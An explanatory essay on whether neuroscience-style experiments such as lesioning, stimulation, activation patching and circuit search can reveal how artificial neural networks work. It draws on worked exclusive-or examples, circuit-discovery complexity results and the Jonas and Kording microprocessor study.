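# Whether neuroscience-style experiments on artificial neural networks can reveal how they work

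## What a neuroscience-style experiment on an artificial network is

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many small calculations feed their results to one another. These networks recognise images, translate, play games and write chatbot replies. Engineers choose a network's layout and the material it learns from, but an automatic training procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. A network can therefore do a task well without anyone knowing how.

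Neuroscientists have three basic ways of studying how a brain works. They record the activity of a part, damage or silence it, or stimulate it. A neuroscience-style experiment on an artificial network does the same things to parts of a computer program. Researchers hope such experiments will reveal the network's *mechanism*, meaning its parts, what each part does, and how the parts interact to produce a behaviour.

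### Units, weights and training

The basic element is the *unit*, or artificial neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight* (the strength of that connection), adds up the products along with a constant, the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's *activation*. In the plainest design, the multilayer perceptron, units stand in layers, and each layer takes its input only from the layer before. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, write the rule for a whole layer as

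$$r^{(l)} = f(W^{(l)} r^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)})$$

where $r^{(l)}$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, $W^{(l)}$ the table of weights leading into it, $b^{(l)}$ its biases and $f$ the simple function.

The weights start at random values. In the commonest kind of training the network receives inputs with known right answers, such as images of handwritten digits and the digit in each. A *loss* measures how far the outputs fall from those answers. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and the training program moves the weight a little the other way:

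$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and biases, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. After many such steps, each on a small random batch of examples, the loss is low and the weights are saved, with no record of what each weight does.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running sum of vectors, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a stream of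 4,096 numbers at each position.

Two kinds of component write to the stream, *attention heads* and *feed-forward layers*. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes a vector from the stream at each position, takes a weighted mixture of those vectors, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream at the receiving position. The mixing weights determine where the information comes from, and a separate set of matrices determines what the head reads and how it writes it. In models that generate text, a head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. Feed-forward layers are small two-layer networks that typically contain four times as many units as the stream has numbers. They handle each token position independently, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). After the last layer, the model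 converts the stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

Since a head's output is one term in a sum, an experimenter can remove it and leave the other heads in the same layer unchanged, though the effects spread to later layers, which read the altered sum. *Weight Patching* (2026) accordingly treats attention heads and single feed-forward units as the basic parts on which to intervene. The individual numbers in the stream are a less natural target because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read and write it, without changing the model's behavior.

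### Recording, lesioning and stimulating

In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began their classic recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. They showed the cats spots of light and black dots, and for about a month the cells did not respond. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, describes a cell that gave nothing useful for three or four hours and then fired "like a machine gun" as they slid a glass slide into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the slide's edge cast on the retina, not to the dot on the slide, and it responded to that line only within a narrow range of orientations. A plot of such a cell's response against the angle of the line is called a *tuning curve*. To get one for an artificial unit, a researcher runs lines at every angle through the network and records the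 unit's activation for each. The same runs also give the activations of every other unit.

A recording can show that activity goes along with something in the world, but not whether the rest of the system uses that activity. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) describes visual neurons that are consistently tuned to mismatched patterns in the two eyes, even though these patterns produce no coherent impression of depth. Similarly, motor cortex activity correlates with movement in many studies, yet when Lopes and colleagues destroyed the motor cortex in rats, the animals learned to cross a row of steps as well as intact ones did. The teaching text *Manipulating*, which retells the experiment, adds that the lesioned rats, unlike the intact ones, stopped for several seconds when they first encountered an unstable step.

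Disabling a part, as Lopes and colleagues did, is called a *lesion*. The best-known human case is the patient H.M., whom Scoville and Milner (1957) describe in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*. To treat his epilepsy, a surgeon had removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, extending about 8 centimetres from the tips and including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards H.M. scored 112 on an intelligence test, compared with 104 before the operation, but half an hour after lunch he could not remember having eaten. Scoville and Milner linked the memory loss to a particular region by comparing ten patients. Those with damage to the hippocampus and the neighbouring gyrus on both sides had lasting memory problems, while a patient who had lost only tissue further forward remembered well.

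An experimenter lesions, or *ablates*, a unit in an artificial network by replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many inputs, and then measures the network's performance again. *Manipulating* also describes work by Fakhar and Hilgetag, who took a tiny network that played the arcade game Space Invaders and silenced its nodes one at a time. Some lesions lowered the score more than others, and two raised it.

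Salzman and colleagues, whose experiments Cicmil and Krug review, used stimulation to add neural activity in monkeys that watched a cloud of moving dots and reported its overall direction with an eye movement. They found a site in the motion area MT whose cells preferred, say, upward motion, and passed a current of 10 microamperes through it on a random half of the trials. On those trials the monkeys reported upward motion more often, for both easy and hard displays. The bias disappeared when the current was 80 microamperes, which also made the monkeys worse at the task overall, and when the electrode moved by roughly a tenth of a millimetre. The effect therefore depends on a small group of similarly tuned cells. It is evidence that these cells contribute to the judgement, which recording alone could not show.

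The artificial counterpart is *steering*, in which the experimenter adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the network runs and observes how the output changes. The pattern can be added to the residual stream or to a particular component. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) uses the outputs of attention heads at the last token of the prompt.

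### What "controlled" and "reversible" mean for a network

The numbers in a running network are either weights, which are stored and stay the same from one input to the next, or activations, which the program computes afresh for each input. Most of the experiments above change only activations. A lesion of this kind is an added instruction that replaces a certain unit's value with zero whenever the program computes it. Removing the instruction restores the intact network, because the stored weights never changed. An experimenter who wants to alter the weights does so in a copy, and can make as many copies as the computer has room for, each with a different lesion.

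"Controlled" means that the same input can run again from the same state with one thing changed. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe a procedure that makes this concrete, *activation patching*. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter runs the Eiffel Tower sentence and saves the activations, runs the Colosseum sentence normally, and then runs the Colosseum sentence again with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the answer moves towards Paris, the swap moved it, because nothing else differed between the last two runs. (Rounding can differ slightly on some hardware. Where a model picks its next token by chance, the experimenter fixes the random numbers or compares the scores before the pick.)

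Neuroscientists use "reversible" more loosely. Silencing neurons with light or exciting them with a current is reversible in that the light or current stops, but the brain may have learned something in the meantime. Cicmil and Krug report an experiment in which Ni and Maunsell trained monkeys to detect weak currents in primary visual cortex. As the monkeys learned, they became worse at seeing faint stimuli in the corresponding part of the visual field, and their sight returned to its earlier level only after retraining on the visual task. An artificial network doesn't learn from being tested unless someone runs the training procedure on it.

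The comparison between runs shows precisely how a particular change affected a particular output. This is narrower than showing what the changed part contributes when nobody interferes with it.

### What would count as having recovered a mechanism

The vision scientist David Marr held that an information-processing system can be described at several levels, and that fully understanding it requires all of them. Marr and Poggio listed four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, but the version in general use has three. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains these with a cash register. The problem it solves is addition. Its algorithm might be to add the rightmost decimal digits first and carry, though a register could also work in binary. The implementation might be gears or silicon. Many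 algorithms can add, and many devices can carry out each algorithm, so a description at one level doesn't fully determine the others.

Claims about language models can be sorted the same way. A claim about the problem might be that a model completes sentences grammatically. A claim about the algorithm might be that it finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and matches the verb to it. A claim about implementation might be that a certain set of units carries the subject's number. Even a long list of important units does not specify an algorithm. In 2024, He and colleagues judged that most research on the inner workings of networks had focused on implementation.

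The biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed a more practical standard in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). The paper imagines biologists trying to fix a broken transistor radio of about a hundred components by removing parts from working radios one at a time. One biologist finds a wire whose loss stops the music, then the aerial it leads to, which they name the Most Important Component. A rival finds a different part that some radios need instead, and the two argue until a third researcher discovers the switch that determines which part matters. The biologists eventually catalogue all the parts, their connections and the effects of removing each one. They can then replace a visibly burnt part, but they still can't do what a repairman could, which is fix a radio whose parts are undamaged but out of tune. Lazebnik attributes this difference to language, because the biologists' arrows lack the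 quantities that let an engineer calculate from a circuit diagram what the radio will do.

An artificial network is close to the worst case for Lazebnik's biologists because the units in a layer are usually all of one kind and differ only in their weights, so nearly every fault is a fault of tuning. But one can easily repair a network without understanding it, by reloading the original file. Repair therefore demonstrates understanding only if the repairer works out the correct values from an account of how the network operates.

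A related test is whether a part can be replaced. Jonas and Kording (2017), who tried neuroscience's methods on a simulated chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, suggest that one understands a part when one can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic component. A person has to write that replacement from the proposed account. If one instead trained a second network to imitate the part, the whole could still work, but both the part and its imitation would need explaining.

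The last test is prediction. Someone who knows the mechanism should be able to predict what an untried intervention will do, and by how much. This is probably the hardest of the tests to pass by luck, because the prediction has to be made before the result is known. It is also easy to apply to a network, where trying a new intervention takes only one more run.

### A small network worked through

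A network small enough to check by hand shows how far apart locating and explaining can be. The task is "exclusive or": the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single layer of weights cannot do this, but, as the textbook chapter *Breaking Through* explains, one intermediate layer is enough. Take two intermediate units and an output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

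| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | Output with $h_2$ set to 0 | Output with $h_1$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Recording shows that $h_2$ is active only when both inputs are on, and lesioning it makes the network's answer wrong only for that input. Given these consistent results so far, a researcher might reasonably report that $h_2$ is the "both on" unit and that it suppresses the output.

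However, the veto story is wrong about how this network works. The unit $h_1$ counts the inputs that are on, and in the last row the count is 2. The output is 0 because $h_2$ has a value of 1 and an outgoing weight of −2, which cancels the count. The veto story would be true of a different network, in which the first unit is capped at 1, so that it indicates only whether any input is on, and the outgoing weight of $h_2$ is −1. That network gives the same four answers, and a lesion of $h_2$ again makes only the last one wrong.

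An intervention outside the table distinguishes the two accounts. If we add 1 to $h_2$ when only one input is on, the veto account predicts an output of 0, but the counting network gives −1. The accounts also matter for repair. If the outgoing weight in the counting network drifts from −2 to −1, the last row wrongly comes out as 1, though every recording of $h_1$ and $h_2$ looks normal. A researcher who knows about the count can calculate that the weight must return to −2, while one who believes in the veto would see nothing wrong with a weight of −1.

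## Arguments over whether complete access is enough

Anyone with a network's weights, including those of the largest language models, can run whatever further test would distinguish between two accounts of how the network works, such as the counting and veto accounts of exclusive-or. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that this access exists, but people disagree about whether it is enough to recover a mechanism.

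In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that for decades most people thought trained networks were inscrutable "black boxes". He credits Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, as one of the first to attempt a systematic research programme for understanding them.

### Olah's list of advantages

Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six ways artificial networks are easier to study than brains. The most obvious is that researchers can record every unit's response to millions of images, without noise or fatigue, and return later to the same units. Neuroscientists can record from only some neurons, have limited choice over which ones, and can present only a limited number of stimuli.

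Researchers can also see every weight in an artificial network. Neuroscientists put great effort into mapping the *connectome*, the graph of which neurons connect to which, but even a complete map would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. The weights show both, and Olah thinks a researcher who is willing to look can read algorithms directly off them.

Many image-recognition networks also have far fewer distinct units than their size suggests. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a unit that detects a vertical edge in one corner has identical copies everywhere else. Olah estimates that this sharing often cuts the number of distinct units in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of the image network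 InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct units, few enough to study every one. The advantage is smaller in language models, because a transformer with 32 layers can have more than half a million distinct feed-forward units even though it also reuses its weights at every token position.

Another advantage is *feature visualisation*. The experimenter starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it so that a chosen unit responds more strongly. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting whole heads, only ears, fur, or something in the background that often accompanies dogs. Olah argues that if the optimised image contains a complete head, the unit must be detecting heads, since everything in the image is there because it raised the activation. He notes, however, that researchers also impose extra constraints to make the images legible. Neuroscientists have tried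 the same method using an artificial network as a substitute for the brain, but parts of the resulting image may be there only because they excite the artificial network.

The method can mislead because it finds only what a unit responds to most. In the counting network for exclusive-or, "both on" is the input that most excites both $h_1$, whose activation is then 2, and $h_2$. Someone who looked only at the optimised inputs would give both units the same label and miss that one of them counts.

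The remaining advantages Olah describes are that artificial networks are easy to edit and that researchers can all study the same one. By 2021 researchers had removed trees from generated images by silencing units and had blinded a game-playing program to one particular enemy. One group had rewritten a large piece of an image network by hand and spliced it back in, which is close to the replacement test that Jonas and Kording proposed. Because everyone can download the same file, researchers can build on one another's findings about the same unit. Olah's colleagues all know unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 as a car detector, for example. The experiments also cause no animal suffering, although Olah thinks it is worth asking whether artificial networks might one day deserve moral consideration.

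Most of this list concerns how easily researchers can get evidence. Olah moves from evidence to understanding in the passage on weights, which says that "in principle we have everything we need". That is true in the sense that the weights determine everything the network does. But it doesn't follow that a person can get from the weights to an account short enough to reason with, or that only one such account exists.

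In 2026 Olah gave a keynote to neuroscientists by video link at the Cosyne conference in Lisbon. He asked that the recording stay off YouTube, so the available account is an attendee's, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), written about a month later with the help of notes. According to the attendee, Olah asked the audience to help work out what language models are doing. He argued that brains and models both have neurons and that models are easier to study, so if researchers can't figure out the models, they probably can't figure out the brain either.

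The attendee agreed with the argument but thought it was aimed at the wrong audience, because many scientists who wanted to study intelligence in general had already left for AI, and those who remained tended to care about animals. The attendee admitted being more interested in worm intelligence than in "the superhuman variety". This is a good reason to decline the invitation, but it is not an objection to the argument.

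### Lindsay's proposal to test the tools

Complete access is also useful to researchers who have no interest in artificial networks for their own sake. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that neuroscientists rely on a common set of analysis methods with little evidence that they lead to correct accounts of how a circuit computes. A method can be mathematically sound and give interesting results but still mislead. She proposes trying the methods on artificial networks, where researchers can check the results.

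In her procedure, the researcher applies a standard method to a trained network, states the hypothesis it suggests about how the network works, and then runs the experiment that would best test that hypothesis. In a brain, that experiment is often impossible, and researchers can always excuse an explanation that falls short by pointing to something like input from a region that nobody recorded. An artificial network has no unrecorded regions, so if the explanation still falls short, the analysis is at fault.

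Lindsay argues, against an obvious objection, that artificial networks don't have to be brains for neuroscience methods to work on them. If two species perform the same task, a good method should work on both, and it may well reveal that they do the task differently. The network only has to satisfy the method's assumptions about its data. This seems right, but it means the case has to be made separately for each method. For example, a method that relies on the timing of individual nerve impulses can't be used on a network whose units produce one number per input.

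Lindsay sees an advantage in nobody knowing how the trained network works. Researchers who already know the answer may steer the analysis towards it, and those who build a test system by hand tend to build in the kind of mechanism they expect. A method passes a harder test when it uncovers something unexpected that later experiments confirm.

Her proposal therefore depends on how demanding the confirming experiment is. The veto account of exclusive-or correctly predicts which answer goes wrong when $h_2$ is lesioned, so a researcher who stopped there would accept both a false account and the method that produced it. A failure is also hard to interpret when the true mechanism is unknown, because either the method is poor or the network has no simple description to find. Testing a method on a system whose workings are known removes that ambiguity but introduces the biases that Lindsay describes,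 so the two kinds of test complement each other.

### Whether a trained network has a short description

Lindsay's procedure requires a hypothesis that a person can state. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) agree with Olah about access, writing that researchers can run any experiment they might want on a network trained on a complex task. But they doubt that a person could state how such a network works, because the explanation may be too long.

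Fewer than 100 lines of code, simple enough for a student to understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network's knowledge lies in millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to them. Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding requires a compact description, and that how compact it can be depends on the task. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has no known short list of rules for good play, and any list leaves out rules that matter a good deal.

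They expect recognising objects to be more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from other facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. A system that knows such things about thousands of kinds of object has to store them. In 2019, methods for shrinking networks could not readily reduce one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand the shrunken versions either.

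Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers should describe a network by the objective, learning rule and architecture that produced it, along with a pointer to the training data. They recommend the same for the brain, whose rules of development and learning may be much simpler than the connections that result.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that a description has to include the information stored in the network, which is open to question. A dictionary contains many unrelated facts, but "look the word up alphabetically" is a short and accurate account of how to use it. An account of how a network retrieves a fact could be similarly short, even if a list of the facts would be very long. Lillicrap and Kording allow that such partial descriptions may be interesting, but they deny that one could be a working model of the whole network. They are probably right about that, but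 someone who wants to know how a network makes a verb agree with its subject doesn't need a working model of the whole.

Their alternative also leaves out something that a mechanism should include. Take another network for exclusive-or, with the same layout as the counting network:

$$h_3 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \quad h_4 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1), \quad y = h_3 + h_4$$

This network compares the inputs and responds if either is larger than the other. Like the counting network, it gets all four answers right, so both have a loss of zero. The two can have the same objective, data, learning rule and architecture, and differ only in their weights. Rerunning the training from the same random start would show which network it produced, but only by producing the weights again.

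Lindsay's reply to the pessimists is more modest. She writes that a satisfying description isn't guaranteed, but that it seems reasonable to expect one shorter than a list of all the weights and activations. If extensive work on artificial networks showed otherwise, neuroscientists would need to know. Lillicrap and Kording concede that it may eventually be possible to understand such a network. They also mention properties that could make brains easier to understand than artificial networks, such as strong modularity or approximate linearity. If brains do have these properties, Olah's inference in Lisbon fails, because artificial networks would be harder to describe despite being easier to experiment on.

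### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if short descriptions exist, there may be too many of them. Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's parts and connections that reproduces a behaviour without the rest, and then speak of "the" circuit for that behaviour, as if there were only one. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on multilayer perceptrons trained on simple logical functions and small enough to search exhaustively. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), when they looked for a circuit first and interpreted it afterwards, they found several circuits that made no errors, each with several valid interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for a place in the network where it fitted, several different algorithms fitted. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically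 with the size of the network.

The two exclusive-or networks show how this can happen. Put all four units into one network, add up their contributions, and let the answer be 1 if the total is above 0.5:

| Inputs | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | $h_3 + h_4$ | Total | Total with $h_2$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

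Six of the fifteen ways to keep at least one unit give the right answer on every input. Two of the six are minimal, meaning that removing either unit causes errors: the counting pair $h_1, h_2$ and the comparing pair $h_3, h_4$. The pairs share no units and use different algorithms. A search that tries to remove units one at a time ends with the comparing pair if it starts with $h_1$, and with the counting pair if it starts with $h_3$ and $h_4$.

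Lesioning single units doesn't settle the matter. Only removing $h_2$ causes a mistake, because nothing then cancels $h_1$ when it reaches 2. The comparing pair can do the whole task without $h_2$, but a researcher would conclude from these lesions that $h_2$ is indispensable.

For this network the correct account is that both pairs run in parallel. The ambiguity arises because the test checks only whether the answer is right. If a circuit also has to reproduce the network's total, which is 2 when one input is on, neither pair passes alone. A stricter test of this kind can eliminate many false candidates, but researchers still have to choose the test, even with complete access. Some ambiguity of interpretation also remains under a stricter test. For example, someone who records only whether each unit is on or off will describe the counting pair as "either, but not both".

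Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The main task was copying. The model sees five words, followed by a target word and ten unrelated words. It then sees the first five words again and should produce the target next. They made versions of the task with rarer and more common words and searched for a circuit in each version three times. Including a control condition that mixed the words, this gave 75 circuits.

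Their search program, ACDC, treats the model as a graph in which attention heads and feed-forward layers are the nodes. For each connection, or edge, it substitutes the value from a scrambled prompt in which the five words don't recur. It discards edge $e$ from the current circuit $C$ if

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{C \setminus \{e\}}\right) < \tau$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the intact model's next-token probability distribution, $p_{C \setminus \{e\}}$ is the distribution without that edge, KL measures how far the second distribution departs from the first, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher chooses. In the largest model, the circuit Makou and colleagues used to set the threshold kept 2.6% of 80,581 edges.

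Makou and colleagues conclude that the search program draws one circuit from a large set of equivalent ones, so different circuits need not mean separate mechanisms. The circuits it found for rare and common words differed, and those for rarer words were systematically larger. But edges found with one set of words also helped with the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations were interchangeable between rare and common words. Repeated searches with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits.

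The tests could have detected a real difference. In six small transformers trained to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another, the same procedure found two circuits that differed in both structure and function. The result for the Pythia models is limited because the circuits don't distinguish between token positions or between the different signals that one component may carry.

This is more encouraging than the results from tiny networks. Circuits with different edges may still be compatible explanations of how the model works, and researchers can check this by testing each circuit on the conditions that produced the others. They also have to test only the edges they found. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which raised the apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

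### Which searches are too hard

A researcher who wants to find the smallest circuit, or list every circuit, also has to deal with the number of possible candidates. Four units have 15 non-empty subsets, and 30 units have more than a billion. Testing every subset is infeasible for any network of interest, so the researcher needs a faster method, if one exists.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyse how hard many versions of the circuit search are in multilayer perceptrons. They mainly ask whether a search can be done in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. A proposed solution to an *NP-complete* problem is quick to check, but no known method finds solutions in polynomial time in every case. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem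 would provide one for all of them.

| What the researcher asks for | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Units that respond strongly to every example in one set and to none in another | Polynomial time |
| A circuit that gives the network's answer on one input, and one unit whose removal breaks it | Polynomial time |
| A circuit below a given size that gives the network's answer on one input | NP-complete |
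| A circuit below a given size that gives the network's answer on every possible input | Harder still (complete for a class above NP) |
| A set of units below a given size whose removal changes the answer on one input | NP-complete |
| A set of units below a given size whose patched activations carry one input's answer over to other given inputs | NP-complete |
| The number of circuits below a given size that work on one input | #P-complete (the counting counterpart of NP-complete) |

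The second search is quick because it takes at most one run per unit. It starts with the whole network and removes units one by one. If the empty network gives a different answer from the whole network, the answer must change at some step. The units present just before that step are the circuit, and the unit removed is the breaking point. However, the circuit may still contain many units that do nothing.

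Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of programs like ACDC. These programs run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to find minimal circuits but well suited to finding circuits with a known breaking point. The hard searches stay hard even in shallow networks. Settling for a circuit close to the smallest size doesn't help either, because Adolfi and colleagues rule out several kinds of guaranteed approximation.

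These conclusions depend on unproved assumptions. NP-hardness is a barrier only if P differs from NP, and the results about shallow networks depend on a similar conjecture.

The theoretical results are more discouraging for biological circuits. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) prove that finding the neurons a behaviour requires is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. They do this by showing that simulating such a circuit is already PSPACE-hard. This part of the difficulty doesn't carry over to a multilayer perceptron, which needs only one pass through its layers to produce an answer.

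*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, describes the complexity results as "insurmountable" barriers. It says that the number of silencing experiments needed to fully understand a circuit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This is a fair warning for someone who can only silence neurons and observe the effects, because the behaviour might depend on any combination of them. Someone who has the weights can also read the network's formulas, which in the four-unit network show both pairs without any lesions. Even with the weights, though, the calculation can take too long.

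Adolfi and colleagues say that their results should not stop efforts to interpret networks. A worst-case result means that any fast method fails on some networks, but trained networks may not be among them. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, although they read the experiments so far as evidence against it. Researchers can also translate the single-input searches into satisfiability, a standard logic problem for which good practical programs exist. They may not need the smallest circuit either, since one with some unnecessary parts would still pass the test of prediction if it correctly predicted the effects of new interventions.

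The harder limit arises when a circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because the translation into satisfiability is then unavailable. In practice, researchers check a circuit on a finite set of examples, and a circuit that passes can still fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why some published circuits looked faithful but turned out not to be.

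## Tests on systems whose workings are known

In a *known-answer test*, researchers apply a method to a system whose mechanism people already understand, usually because they designed it, and see whether the method finds that mechanism. Researchers use these tests because a trained network comes with no correct account of its mechanism to compare a proposed circuit with.

### The microprocessor study

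In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagined researchers who measured a computer's voltages and heat, compared machines damaged with a hammer in different places, and published paper after paper without learning how a computer works. Jonas and Kording actually ran similar experiments, on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, without noise.

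Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing.

Computer engineering students learn how a microprocessor works. It reads an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip, an arithmetic unit does the addition. This unit is made of one-bit adders, each built from a few logic gates, and each gate is built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's standard methods would lead towards a description like this one.

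They first analyzed the wiring with an algorithm they had developed for brain wiring diagrams, which sorts elements by their connections. In the area around three registers, it found several "types" of transistor. One type stored information in time with the chip's clock, two mostly inverted signals, and another controlled traffic between the registers and a shared data line. These groups are real in a sense, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The groups reflect where the designers placed each transistor and don't show what the whole arrangement computes.

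In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Of these lesions, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors that affected only one game belong to parts such as adders, which serve any program that needs them, but a researcher who had only the lesion results might conclude that some were specific to Donkey Kong. Presumably a game survived a lesion when its start-up code didn't depend on the damaged part, so adding a fourth game would change the list of transistors that seem specific to one game.

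To get tuning curves, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotted each transistor's recent switching rate against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors showed strong tuning, some with a single clean peak. None of the five examples they show has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. They think the tuning probably comes from differences between stages of the game. If the chip runs different code while the screen is dark, for instance, every transistor that this code uses heavily will look tuned to darkness.

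The chip's group statistics also resembled those of brains. Among 64 transistors, most pairs had little or no correlation, which suggests that they act independently. But when Jonas and Kording shuffled the data to make the transistors truly independent, the shuffled data gave a badly wrong estimate of how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often hope it will reveal how the neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

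Averaging the activity within each region of the chip, as an electrode or a brain scanner does in a brain, gave rhythms that differed between regions. Their power fell with frequency roughly in the pattern that some neuroscientists take as a sign of a brain organising itself near a critical point. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation and carry no messages between regions.

Jonas and Kording then applied *Granger causality* to these regional averages. One signal "Granger-causes" another if the past of both signals predicts the second better than the second's past alone. The analysis correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator (the register that collects results) and that the instruction decoder influences the status bits. But it also found communication during Donkey Kong between two parts of the decoder, which decode independently, and it missed the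 accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall. Someone without the chip's design could not have told which of these results were correct.

Last, Jonas and Kording used *dimensionality reduction* to describe the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of six patterns. They chose six because it gave the most interpretable results, then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both findings are correct, but they don't explain how the chip adds two numbers or selects its next instruction.

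The methods failed in two ways. The brightness tuning and some of the Granger arrows were misleading. The findings about the clock signal and the transistor groups were correct but didn't explain the computation, and more data of the same kind would not have helped, since Jonas and Kording already had all of it.

### Whether the chip was a fair test

When Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some of the audience said they had had the same idea ten years earlier, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Others told him he was taking the analogy too far and attacking a straw man.

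The straw-man charge is partly fair. Jonas and Kording write that they were testing the "naïve use" of these methods, and they acknowledge that newer ones might do better. They defend their choice by pointing out that graduate courses teach these methods and large parts of neuroscience use them. I think the critics could raise a bigger weakness, which that defence does not address.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied each method separately and didn't use the result of one to design the next experiment. Someone who had found transistors whose activity varied with brightness could have forced them on or off and looked at the screen, which would probably have shown that the brightness explanation was wrong. The study is therefore strong evidence against drawing conclusions from a single analysis, but weaker evidence against drawing them after further experiments.

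Another objection is that starting a game involves too many computations at once for a lesion to isolate any of them. Jonas and Kording agree, and write that the lesions would have meant more if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They used whole games because neuroscientists face the same difficulty. Even a simple laboratory task draws on attention, perception and movement together. Researchers who study language models can isolate a computation better by comparing two prompts that differ in a single word.

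The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary from one occasion to the next, have spare circuits that compensate for damage, and rewire themselves as they learn. Evolution shaped them over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. Jonas and Kording reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one type of element, no randomness and far fewer modules. They see little reason to expect methods that fail on the chip to work better on a brain.

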